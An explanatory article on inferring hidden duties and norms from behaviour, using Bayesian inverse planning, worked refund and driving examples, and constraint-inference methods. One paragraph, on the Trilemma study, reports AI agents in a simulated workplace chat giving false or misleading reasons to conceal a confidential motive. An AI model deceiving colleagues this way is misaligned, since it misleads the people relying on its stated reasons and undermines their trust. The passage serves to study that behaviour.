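# Inferring the hidden duties that constrain other agents' choices

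## What a hidden duty is and why it is hard to see

A hidden duty is a requirement that constrains an agent's behaviour but that an observer cannot see. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study how observers can infer such a duty from behaviour, because observers who miss it tend to attribute the behaviour to something else and then make poor predictions.

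Suppose a driver leaves the motorway for a slower, safer road because he has a passenger in his care. An onlooker who does not know about the passenger will probably conclude that he likes the slow road or never learned the fast one, and will expect him to take the slow road again tomorrow, when he drives alone. Someone who knows about the passenger will expect him to return to the motorway. Similarly, suppose a shop clerk refuses a refund because company policy forbids refunds without a receipt. A customer who has never heard of the policy may think the clerk unkind and expect a friendlier colleague to give the refund, but one who knows the policy will expect every clerk in the shop to refuse, and this clerk to give the refund at once if the receipt turns up.

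A duty is a requirement that holds whatever the agent wants. The clerk may feel sorry for the customer and still have to refuse. An obligation is a duty to do something, such as returning a tray, and a prohibition is a duty not to do something, such as entering a marked zone. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) define both precisely for a simulated orchard. A prohibition applies at all times. For example, an agent may not step onto a square that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger and a deadline, so an agent in the cleaner's role who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. They note that either form can be rewritten as the other. However, an observer can see a breach of a prohibition immediately but has to wait until the deadline has passed to see a breach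 of an obligation.

A norm is a duty that members of a community, or everyone in a role, share, and their reactions usually uphold it. A sanction is a visible penalty or rebuke that follows a breach. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) counts everything from imprisonment to frowns and gossip as sanctions. It also describes norms as largely arbitrary in content, different from one situation to the next, and mostly automatic for the people who follow them. These traits make norms harder for an observer to infer, because nobody can deduce an arbitrary norm from what would be sensible, and the people who follow it may not have it in mind.

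Physical limits don't reveal a norm either. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, which the community enforces with sanctions rather than barriers. In the paper's simulated cafés and shops, a forbidden move works exactly like any other, and a red X appears on the agent only after it has made the move.

### Three kinds of hidden duty

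Hidden duties differ in who else has them, and this decides where an observer can look for more evidence.

Some hidden duties are norms of a whole community. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. One diner carries a tray to the far end of the room to return it, which might be a personal quirk. Another leaves without returning theirs, and a third person loudly tells them off. Tan and Ong propose that people think of a norm as a constraint shared by all the agents in a setting, and of a desire as belonging to one agent. If so, the visitor can combine evidence from different strangers. Each diner who takes the trouble to cross the room makes the norm more likely, even though one diner's behavior is little evidence of what another wants.

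Other duties come with a role. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, whose account is used in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), holds that role obligations attach to a person's position in a social structure. They are neither contractual nor freely chosen, though they depend partly on acceptance. The clerk's duty is of this kind, since it also binds the colleague at the next till and lapses when the clerk goes home. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people interpret behaviour in such cases using a separate intuitive theory based on roles and rules, rather than the more familiar one based on beliefs and desires.

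One sign of this is how easily people swap one holder of a role for another. In an August 2026 study, Jara-Ettinger, Dunham and their Yale colleague Aaron Baker had 300 American adults read short stories a few words at a time, according to Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work*. In one story, a truck blocks someone's car, and the complaint goes to someone other than the person who parked it. Averaged over three stories, readers took 1,352 milliseconds to read the last few words when one postal worker stood in for another, close to the 1,328 they took when nobody changed places. They took 1,566 when one customer stood in for another. The stories named each role, but an observer of a hidden duty often has to guess the role as well. Chen (2014) proposed that people make that guess spontaneously, much as someone who hears that an old lady jumped over a fence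 infers that the fence is low.

The remaining duties are owed to one particular person, such as a passenger, a friend, or a principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The kinds of duty overlap, since the clerk's employer is also a principal. But when a duty is owed to a single person, there may be no other agent to compare with. The observer can then only compare how this agent acts when that person is involved with how the agent acts otherwise.

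Asking an agent for its reasons sometimes reveals a hidden duty, but the answer is least reliable when the duty includes secrecy. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested this in a simulated company chat where AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the employees have said in private messages that they avoid a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment. Their agents read the messages and push for the task that does not involve him, and another agent presses them for concrete reasons. To everyone else in the chat, the push could look like a preference for the task or a better fit. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 acted on the wish to avoid Bob. Of those, 107 made false claims about fit or scheduling, or presented some true consideration as the real reason. Disclosure fell from 71% when the agents' instructions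 did not mention confidentiality to 1% when they strongly instructed the agents to keep confidences.

### Rival explanations of the same act

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, state the basic difficulty with roles, which is that personal preference alone, the role alone, or any mixture of the two can explain anything a person in a role does. Preference is also only one of the alternatives to duty. The driver's choice of the slow road has at least five explanations besides his duty to the passenger, and we can tell them apart by how he would behave if something changed.

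| Explanation of the slow road | What changes | What the driver then does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the passenger | The passenger gets out | Takes the motorway |
| Taste for the slow road | The passenger gets out | Stays on the slow road |
| False belief that the motorway is closed | Someone corrects him | Takes the motorway, even with the passenger |
| Inability: the car cannot reach motorway speed | A mechanic repairs the car | Takes the motorway, even with the passenger |
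| Habit | The passenger gets out | Stays on the slow road at first, and may change over later trips |
| Fear of a sanction: the passenger would complain | The passenger sleeps and will never know | Takes the motorway |

No single change to the trip distinguishes all of these explanations. When the passenger gets out, the duty and the fear of her complaint disappear together, and a driver moved by either one goes back to the motorway. A trip with the passenger asleep is needed to tell those two apart. Habit and taste look the same on the first drive without her. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe habit as behaviour that depends on a history of reinforcement rather than planning, so a habitual driver can keep to a road for some time after the reason for it has gone.

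Inability and duty are easy to confuse because both lead to the same refusal. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which sets out categories for judging people's conduct in social scenarios, treats four questions as separate: whether a person had the practical means to prevent an outcome, whether an authority put pressure on them, whether they could foresee the outcome, and whether a role or relationship gave them a duty of care. If a clerk can't pay a refund because the till is broken, a new till would solve the problem, but it wouldn't help a customer whose clerk has the means to pay and is forbidden to by a no-refund policy.

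Fear of a sanction is an unusual alternative to duty as an explanation for compliance, because a sanction usually presupposes a norm. Oldenburg and Tan allow their simulated agents to comply either from intrinsic motivation or because complying benefits them. An observer who mistakes fear for duty can still be right that the norm exists, and be wrong only about what the person will do when unwatched. Taste and duty can also overlap. Tan and Ong note that people may partly internalise a norm, so that complying becomes one of the things they want. A diner who has returned trays for twenty years may still do so in an empty cafeteria abroad, where no norm requires it.

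People tend to explain an action by the person's own traits or views even when they know it was required. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). When the writer had chosen the side freely, readers rated the pro-Castro writer 59.6 on average and the anti-Castro writer 17.4. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9, so the assignment only halved the gap. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Cultural variation in correspondence bias* lists a successful replication of a later study of the effect by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018.

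Psychologists have long called it an error to infer people's attitudes from behavior that their situation called for. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that it need not be one, because instructions don't fully determine what people do. In a 1980 study, fewer than 70% of students told to write in support of a controversial school policy did so, which means that someone who complies is a little more likely than average to agree with the policy. This seems right, and it implies that learning of a duty should weaken an inference about taste but not always cancel it. But an observer who doesn't know about the duty has no reason to weaken the inference at all.

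### A model of choice, and how to run it backwards

To weigh these explanations against each other, we need a model of how agents choose. In the usual model, the agent has a set of available actions, and each outcome has a reward, a number for how much the agent values that outcome before any duty is considered. When actions also change the situation, and so affect later choices, computer scientists call the model a Markov decision process. In a simple maze, for instance, each step has a small negative reward until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

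An agent that always took the best action would be easy to read, but people misjudge, get distracted and change their minds. Most models therefore use a noisy choice rule, known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality, which favours better options without always taking the best:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b

P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and Q(a) is the total reward it can expect if it does. The rationality parameter β sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

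Walker and colleagues apply a two-option version to a visitor who passes a museum's donation jar. If giving is worth one unit more to her than not giving, and β is 1, she gives 73% of the time. If an attendant watching adds another 1.5 units, she gives 92% of the time. A single donation made while the attendant watches is poor evidence of generosity, because most visitors would have given anyway.

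The choice of β strongly affects whether an observer finds a duty. An observer who sets β low will dismiss a detour as noise, while one who sets it high will treat the same detour as strong evidence that something unseen affects the choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed value of β for all of a person's choices.

The rule also has a known weakness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from a short list of assumptions, mainly that an agent's relative preference between two actions does not depend on what else is available. This is reasonable for unrelated options but fails for near-duplicates. Suppose a driver is indifferent between a fast road and a slow one, so the rule gives each a 50% chance. If the map now lists two almost identical versions of the slow road, the rule gives each of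 the three options a third, and the slow route's total share rises to two thirds although nothing about the driver has changed. An observer who lists the options carelessly can therefore infer a preference or a duty that the driver does not have.

This model can represent a duty in two ways. The first is to change the reward. Oldenburg and Tan subtract a penalty whenever an agent expects to break a norm, while Baker, Sharma and colleagues add reward to the tasks a role requires. The second is to remove the forbidden action from the agent's options and share its probability among the remaining actions in proportion to their own probabilities. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but cannot restore a removed action, so a driver in an emergency could still take the motorway under the first treatment but not the second.

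In inverse planning, an observer sees an action and asks which aims, beliefs and limits would have made it a sensible choice. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody saw. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum stress that the problem has no unique answer, and that an observer can solve it only by bringing strong expectations about what people are likely to want. In the version they tested, the observer sees the whole maze, including its walls, and has to infer only the goal. A hidden duty is like a wall that only the agent can see. The observer has to infer both the duty and the goal, and a detour that would have revealed the goal may reveal only the duty.

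### What it means to infer a duty well

An observer can succeed at four different things, and tests of people and programs do not all measure the same one.

The most direct test of whether an observer has inferred a hidden duty is to have it name the rule. In one prompt from *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model plays a newcomer to a community whose norm it hasn't been told. The model has to write down what norm another agent seems to believe in and rate how strongly that agent is teaching or enforcing it. Another test is to predict the agent's next act, which doesn't require putting the rule into words. Someone who has only counted how often clerks refuse refunds may predict well without knowing that receipts matter, until a customer arrives with one.

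Obeying a norm is also different from knowing it. A newcomer can obey a norm by luck or by standing still. Li and colleagues guard against both by counting full success only when the newcomer finishes its own task without a violation, and by arranging each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A newcomer can also know the norm but be unable to carry it out, for example when a community queues in a zigzag and the newcomer cannot work out where to stand. To detect this, they run a control in which they tell OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, so that any remaining failures come from following the norm and not from finding it.

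An observer's inference must also hold in new settings. In a single café, "keep out of the marked zone" and "keep away from the left wall" may fit everything a newcomer has seen, and either belief will keep it out of trouble there. The two rules require different behavior in a shop where the marked zone is in the middle of the floor. Li and colleagues therefore test each newcomer both on the layout where it learned the norm and on one it has never seen. For duties that come with a role, Baker, Sharma and colleagues propose a similar test as future work, in which people predict what an agent will do after leaving the role. An observer who took a clerk's refusals for meanness could predict them perfectly all week but would wrongly expect the clerk to be mean when off duty on Saturday.

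## Working back from a choice to a duty with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. An observer starts with a prior for each hypothesis, meaning how strongly she believes it before the evidence comes in. She multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. She then scales the products so that they add up to 1, and the results are the posteriors, her beliefs after the evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum apply the rule to an agent that moves through a maze towards an unknown goal:

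P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to" (the formula leaves out the scaling). To find the likelihood, the observer plans a route to each possible goal and uses the softmax rule to work out how probable the observed steps would be on the way there. She can also forecast what the agent will do next by predicting its next action under each goal and averaging the predictions, weighting each goal by its posterior.

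In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), Chandra, Li and colleagues run this calculation on an animation of a robot and a cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to reach either a pink tile or a green one. The robot wants to reach one of the tiles or neither, and its attitude to the cheese takes one of five values from very hostile to very helpful. The program starts with 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 equally likely hypotheses and updates their probabilities after every move. In one animation, the cheese reaches the pink tile by itself while the robot goes to the green one. The program infers both destinations but cannot determine whether the robot is helpful, because the cheese needed no help.

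The likelihood also depends on what the observer thinks the agent could have done instead. In one of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's mazes, the agent walks around a wall that has a gap in it. People who watched gave less weight to the goal just behind the wall, because an agent heading there would have used the gap. But if a rule barred the agent from the gap, it would walk around the wall to reach that goal too, and an observer who didn't know the rule would count the detour as evidence against the true goal.

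### Duty and desire as two causes

To avoid that mistake, the observer has to consider a duty as a second hidden cause of the action, beside the agent's desire:

P(duty, desire | action) ∝ P(action | duty, desire) × P(duty, desire)

Her belief in the duty is then the total posterior of every case in which the duty exists, whatever the agent wants.

The last term depends on how duty and desire are linked, and Tan and Ong describe three possibilities. In their joint-effect model, duty and desire affect behaviour separately, so a customer who hears about a refund policy learns nothing about whether the clerk would like to help. They compare this to Kant's distinction between duty and desire. In the desire-mediation model, a duty affects behaviour only by changing what the agent wants, as in Hume's view that desires are the only motives for action. A policy would then produce refusals only by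 making clerks less willing to give refunds. In the fully connected model, a duty affects behaviour both directly and by changing desires. People come to want to comply, and may also expect a social penalty if they don't.

The choice between these models affects how an observer judges the agent. Under the joint-effect model, a policy can excuse a clerk who refuses, because he may well have wanted to help. Under the desire-mediation model it can't, because a refusal is a sign of unwillingness whatever caused it. Under the fully connected model, learning of the policy gives the observer another explanation for the refusal but also makes it more likely that the clerk didn't want to help.

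The models make different predictions about an observer who learns of a policy before anyone has acted. In the joint-effect model, the policy doesn't change what she thinks clerks want, but it does change her forecast of what a particular clerk will do, even if she already knows what he wants. In the desire-mediation model, the policy changes what she thinks clerks want, but it no longer affects her forecast once she knows what a particular clerk wants. In the fully connected model, the policy changes what she thinks clerks want and still affects her forecast once she knows a particular clerk's desires. Tan and Ong's own experiments favour the fully connected model on the whole.

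Baker, Sharma and colleagues use a version of the joint-effect model in which the two causes add up. An agent chooses between tasks, some of which belong to a paid job. Each task has a personal reward between −1 and 1, and each job task has an extra reward between 0 and 1 for how much the agent cares about the job. In one example, the agent picks the job's test-tube task whenever it is on offer, but prefers painting, which is unpaid, to the job's microscope task. The agent may like test tubes best and painting second best, or it may care about the job but hate the microscope. The observer knows which tasks the job requires and only has to infer how much the requirement matters to the agent. With a hidden duty, she has to infer the requirement as well.

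### One refused refund

Suppose a customer returns a kettle a week after the return period has ended, and the clerk refuses to refund her. The customer doesn't know whether the shop has a policy against late refunds. Before the refusal, she thinks the probability that the policy exists is 0.3 and the probability that the clerk wants to help is 0.8. She treats the two as independent, as in the joint-effect model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

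| Policy against late refunds? | Clerk wants to help? | Prior | Chance of refusal | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
| No | Yes | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.13 |
| No | No | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.098 | 0.23 |

The products in the fifth column add up to 0.429, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. The two rows with a policy now add up to 0.64, so a single refusal has more than doubled her belief in the policy. Her belief that the clerk wants to help has fallen from 0.80 to 0.63.

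Another customer, who hasn't considered that there might be a policy, uses only the last two rows. The same refusal lowers her probability that the clerk wants to help from 0.80 to 0.36. She misjudges him, and she also predicts badly, giving the clerk at the next till a 22% chance of refusing, while the customer who allows for a policy gives 67%.

The difference between the two customers comes from explaining away, in which one cause becomes less likely once another accounts for what was seen. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, illustrate it with three types of mosquito that carry the same fever. Normally, bites from different types are independent, so learning that one type bit you doesn't change the chance that another did. But if you know you have the fever, the bites are no longer independent, and learning that one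 type bit you gives you less reason to suspect the others.

Policy and unwillingness are linked in the same way once the clerk has refused. If the customer then sees the policy printed on a sign, her belief that he wants to help rises back to 0.79, almost where it started. If a manager assures her that no such policy exists, it falls to 0.36. The customer who never thought of a policy ends up at the same figure, because leaving a duty out of the model has the same effect as being certain that it doesn't exist. Explaining away also works in the other direction. If she learns that this clerk dislikes helping anyone, her belief in the policy drops from 0.64 to 0.38.

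Cruz and colleagues describe a standard formula for several independent causes of one effect, called the noisy-or:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − v), where the product Π runs over the causes that are present

Here v is the chance that a cause would produce the effect by itself, and λ, the leakage parameter, is the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. The clerk's numbers nearly follow this formula. A willing clerk with no policy against the request refuses 10% of the time, so λ is 0.1. This accounts for broken tills, suspected fraud and any other causes the customer hasn't listed. With v at about 0.89 for the policy and 0.67 for unwillingness, the formula gives a 97% chance of refusal when both are present, compared with 98% in the table.

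People usually explain away less than the formula implies, according to Cruz and colleagues. One reason may be that they don't treat the causes as independent. If strict shops tend to hire unfriendly clerks, for instance, a printed policy is some evidence that the clerk is unfriendly, so it should excuse him less.

### Why a second clerk counts for more

If a second clerk also refuses a late refund, the customer's belief in the policy rises from 0.64 to 0.88. If the first clerk refuses a second time instead, it rises only to 0.77.

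A second refusal by the same clerk is weaker evidence of a policy than a refusal by his colleague, because the first refusal already suggests that he may not want to help. If the shop has no policy, that is probably why he refused, and he has a 48% chance of refusing again. His colleague, who hasn't shown any unwillingness, would refuse only 22% of the time. If there is a policy, either of them would refuse about 92% of the time. The colleague's refusal therefore multiplies the odds on a policy (the chance that it exists divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 4.2, while a second refusal by the first clerk multiplies them by 1.9. Three clerks refusing once each raise the probability of a policy to 0.97, which would take ten refusals from a single clerk.

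When a second clerk also refuses, the customer's belief that the first clerk wanted to help rises from 0.63 to 0.74, although the first clerk has done nothing new. The customer who never thought of a policy can't make this inference. If she goes back to the first clerk and he refuses again, her belief that he wants to help falls to 0.08, while for the customer who allows for a policy it falls only to 0.61.

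This inference depends on Tan and Ong's assumption that the agents share a norm but not desires. If the second clerk is only copying the first, or if a manager hires people who dislike customers, two refusals are only slightly stronger evidence of a duty than one.

When there is no second agent to compare, it also helps to watch the same agent where the duty would not apply. Suppose the first clerk, after refusing the late refund, gives a refund for a kettle returned on time, which a willing clerk does 90% of the time and an unwilling one 30%. This suggests that the clerk is happy to give refunds when he can, so the customer's belief in a policy against late refunds rises from 0.64 to 0.73, nearly as much as it would after a second refusal.

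### A breach and a rebuke

A single breach can undo much of this evidence. Suppose two clerks have refused, leaving the customer's belief in the policy at 0.88, and a third then pays a late refund. Clerks do this about 8% of the time if there is a policy and 78% if there isn't, so her belief falls to 0.44.

Suppose the manager has been watching and tells the third clerk off. If managers do this half the time when a clerk breaks a policy, and 5% of the time when there is no policy, the rebuke brings her belief back up to 0.89, slightly higher than before the breach. If the manager watches and says nothing, her belief falls further, to 0.30. The rebuke is strong evidence because it comes from another person, whose behaviour the third clerk's generosity doesn't explain. Tan and Ong's models work the same way, with one agent who can comply with a norm and another who can enforce it.

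But a rebuke is also an action, so it can have other explanations. In Tan and Ong's models the enforcer has desires too, so a diner who tells someone to return a tray may simply like a tidy cafeteria. If this manager scolds clerks for almost anything, and would have given this rebuke 40% of the time without a policy, the rebuke raises the customer's belief in the policy only from 0.44 to 0.50.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, build a fuller model of this inference. They assume observers think an authority deciding whether to punish weighs the benefit or harm to itself, the harm to the person punished, and whether the punishment is proportionate to the wrong. Observers then simultaneously infer from the authority's choice how selfish and biased it is, how much it cares about justice, and how wrong the act was.

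In one of their experiments, 358 people read about made-up societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". When the story described the authority as caring about justice, readers thought the act was considerably more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. This effect was a little over half as large when the authority was described as not particularly concerned with justice. When readers already knew that the act was harmless, they concluded from the punishment that the authority was biased.

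The same sanction can therefore move two observers' beliefs in opposite directions. Radkani and colleagues give the example of American universities that broke up student protests in 2024. Some people concluded that the protests had broken campus norms, while others concluded that university leaders were biased against the protesters' views. Both groups may have reasoned correctly from different priors. An observer who knows little about the person delivering a sanction should treat it with some caution, but sanctions from several unconnected people would be much harder to explain as personal grudges.

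### When the list is incomplete

The calculation can only find a duty that is among the observer's hypotheses. If the right explanation is missing, the posteriors still add up to 1, so the probability goes to whichever wrong explanation fits best. Often that is desire, as for the customer who never thought of a policy, but it can also be noise. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compare several models of a woman who stops in the street and runs back the other way. A model that allows only one fixed goal can account for her turn only with a low rationality parameter β, which in effect treats her as erratic. Models that allow her to change her mind, or to run an errand on the way, can account for the turn without a low β.

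Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this as a warning sign. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot cannot represent distance from the table as something a person might care about. Ordinary Bayesian inference would only pick out whichever of the robot's hypotheses best fits the push. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the person's aim. If β is low for every aim on the robot's list, the robot can conclude that the list is probably missing something.

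In the refund example, if the customer's model includes no policy, refusals by three different clerks in a row have a probability of about 1%, which should make her doubt the model. With a policy in the model, the probability is 24%. But three refusals by the same clerk have a probability of 7% even without a policy, and she could easily put them down to an unhelpful clerk. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can often explain any single input fairly well, and that the more hypotheses a robot has, the more varied evidence it needs to tell that none of them is right.

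The list of actions the agent could have taken matters as much as the list of duties. Suppose a clerk offers store credit. With invented rewards of 3 for giving cash, 2 for giving credit and 0 for refusing, and β at 1, the softmax rule gives a 26% chance of credit if the clerk is free to give cash, and 88% if a policy rules cash out. An offer of credit would therefore raise a customer's belief in such a policy from 0.30 to 0.59. But if she doesn't realise that cash was possible, she would put the chance of credit at 88% with or without the policy, so the offer wouldn't change her belief.

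Listing an option the agent didn't have causes the opposite problem. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. A hidden prohibition has the same effect, because the observer thinks the agent rejected an option it was never free to take.

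Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from a wrong list of the person's options in simulations where a robot watches a person cross a grid containing lava and infers what the person wants. They scored each error by regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its mistaken beliefs instead of the beliefs it would have had with the right list. The average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one that the person didn't have, and 2.06 when the list also left out some of the person's real options. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad one, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava.

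Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list of options too long rather than too short. This seems sensible for options the observer might overlook, but a longer list won't help the observer work out which options a duty rules out. To do that, the observer has to recalculate the likelihood under each candidate duty, using only the options that duty allows, as in the store credit example.

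The designer of a maze can list all the goals and moves in advance, but no such list exists for a shop. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian approaches to this kind of inference typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, and instead expresses hypotheses as open-ended computer programs. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents likewise learn rules from a large space of candidates. Language models could also supply lists of both goals and moves, because they are trained on many descriptions of what people do and why. For example, in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to suggest other actions that people in a short story might have taken, usually two to four, and leave the inference to a Bayesian model.

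It is less clear that language models would think of the right duties without help. *NormAct* (2026) tested three AI planners on everyday tasks in which an unstated norm applied. They followed the norm in 24.7% of trials, and in 43.9% when the prompt named the norm's broad category. Without that hint, their most common error was failing to recognise that the norm was relevant. The benchmark measures what planners do, and they might do better if asked directly to list the applicable norms. Still, the gain from such a broad hint suggests that an observer would get a longer list of duties from a model by asking about one category at a time, such as safety, privacy or company policy.

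Even then, gaps would remain. Chen and colleagues warn that language models mostly reflect Western norms, that prompting doesn't fully correct this, and that anyone studying another community would need to check the model's suggestions against data from that community. A model's general knowledge is also little help with a rule that one shop made up last week. There, the customer may have to leave some probability for explanations she hasn't thought of and compare what different clerks do.

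## Inferring prohibitions from avoided options, and the limits of doing so

The customer in the refund example started with one candidate policy in mind. An observer who can map the space an agent moves through, such as a road network or a warehouse floor, can instead treat every place and move as possibly forbidden and check which ones the agent seems to avoid. Computer scientists call this constraint inference, which means finding the forbidden states or actions that best explain a set of demonstrations, or recorded courses of behaviour. They want it mainly for machines that must follow rules nobody has managed to write down. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that has to avoid any terrain that would flip it over, a rule that is easy to say but hard to express as a formula.

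An early method by Chou and colleagues (2018) infers that a place is probably prohibited if a demonstrator could have earned more by passing through it but never did. The method produces a set of possible prohibitions but doesn't show which is most likely. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) worked out how to rank them.

### Ranking the candidates

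Scobee and Sastry's model gives a probability to each complete course of action, such as a whole route, instead of to each single move. The probability of a course of action ξ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible course of action. This is the softmax rule applied to whole routes, with the rationality parameter β absorbed into the reward.

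A prohibition C removes every course of action that would break it. The rest keep their rewards, but Z is now a sum over fewer terms, so each of them becomes more probable. If the removed courses had a total probability of m, the new Z is 1 − m times the old one. For N independent demonstrations, this gives

P(demonstrations | C) = P(demonstrations | no prohibition) / (1 − m)^N

as long as none of the demonstrations breaks C. If one does, the probability is zero.

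Scobee and Sastry give every candidate the same prior, so by Bayes' rule the most probable candidate is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so the candidates differ only in m. The best candidate is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the agent did.

Taken literally, this rule would always choose to forbid everything that the agent didn't do. An observer who saw someone cross a park by one path would conclude that the lawn, the benches and all the other paths were off limits. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry allow only small candidates, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that several states or actions can share, such as being unpaved). Their program then builds up a set of prohibitions greedily, one at a time:

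1. Given the prohibitions accepted so far, it calculates how likely a course of action is to include each state, action or feature at least once.
2. It discards every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
3. Of the candidates left, it picks the one with the highest probability from step 1.
4. If adding this prohibition improves the program's predictions by more than a set threshold, it accepts the prohibition and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

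A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves and a couple of features has about 90 small candidates, which can combine in more than 10^27 ways, too many to compare. The greedy procedure may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the accepted prohibitions remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i prohibitions would remove. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below about 63%.

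The program needs a stopping rule because forbidding something the agent never did can't make the demonstrations less probable. Without a threshold, it would keep adding prohibitions until only one path through the park was left open. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, which is zero when they match. They decided against using the probability of the demonstrations because it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, even if the model explains each one equally well.

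### A driver with four routes

Suppose a driver can reach a town in four ways, with these invented rewards:

| Route | Reward | Probability with no prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| A: unpaved track | −1 | 0.53 |
| B: track, then narrow bridge | −2 | 0.20 |
| C: narrow bridge | −2 | 0.20 |
| D: main road | −3 | 0.07 |

He has a passenger, and he takes D. An observer considers two prohibitions he might be under when he carries her: "no track", which would rule out A and B, and "no bridge", which would rule out B and C.

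"No track" removes 0.73 of the probability and raises the chance of D from 0.07 to 0.27. "No bridge" removes 0.39 and raises it only to 0.12, so the greedy procedure picks "no track" first. C then has a probability of 0.73 and D has 0.27, so adding "no bridge" removes 0.73 of the remaining probability and makes D certain. Each prohibition lowers the divergence by 1.31, far more than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their tests, so the program accepts both.

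It would accept both after a single trip, because the divergence depends on how often the driver takes each route and not on how many trips the observer has seen. This seems too quick, since a driver who was barred only from the track would still take the main road more than a quarter of the time. An observer who gives the prohibitions a prior is more cautious. Suppose she thinks that each has a 10% chance of existing, independently of the other. Her beliefs then change as follows if the driver keeps taking D:

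| Trips by D | Neither prohibition | "No track" only | "No bridge" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.99 |

After one trip she still thinks it most likely that neither prohibition exists. Each further trip multiplies the odds of both prohibitions by 3.7 compared with "no track" alone, and by 13.8 compared with neither, so by the third trip she is fairly confident of both. This assumes the driver chooses afresh every time. If he repeats yesterday's route, five trips give her little more evidence than one.

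### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent has to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally. Shorter paths earn more reward. Some squares also have a feature, which is a green or a blue marker. The true rules forbid a feature, certain moves and certain squares. Given 100 demonstrations, the program found prohibitions of all three kinds. All the ones it found were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left.

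The program inferred more false prohibitions when the threshold was lower, and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of the prohibitions it inferred didn't exist. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that the inferred rules are the real ones.

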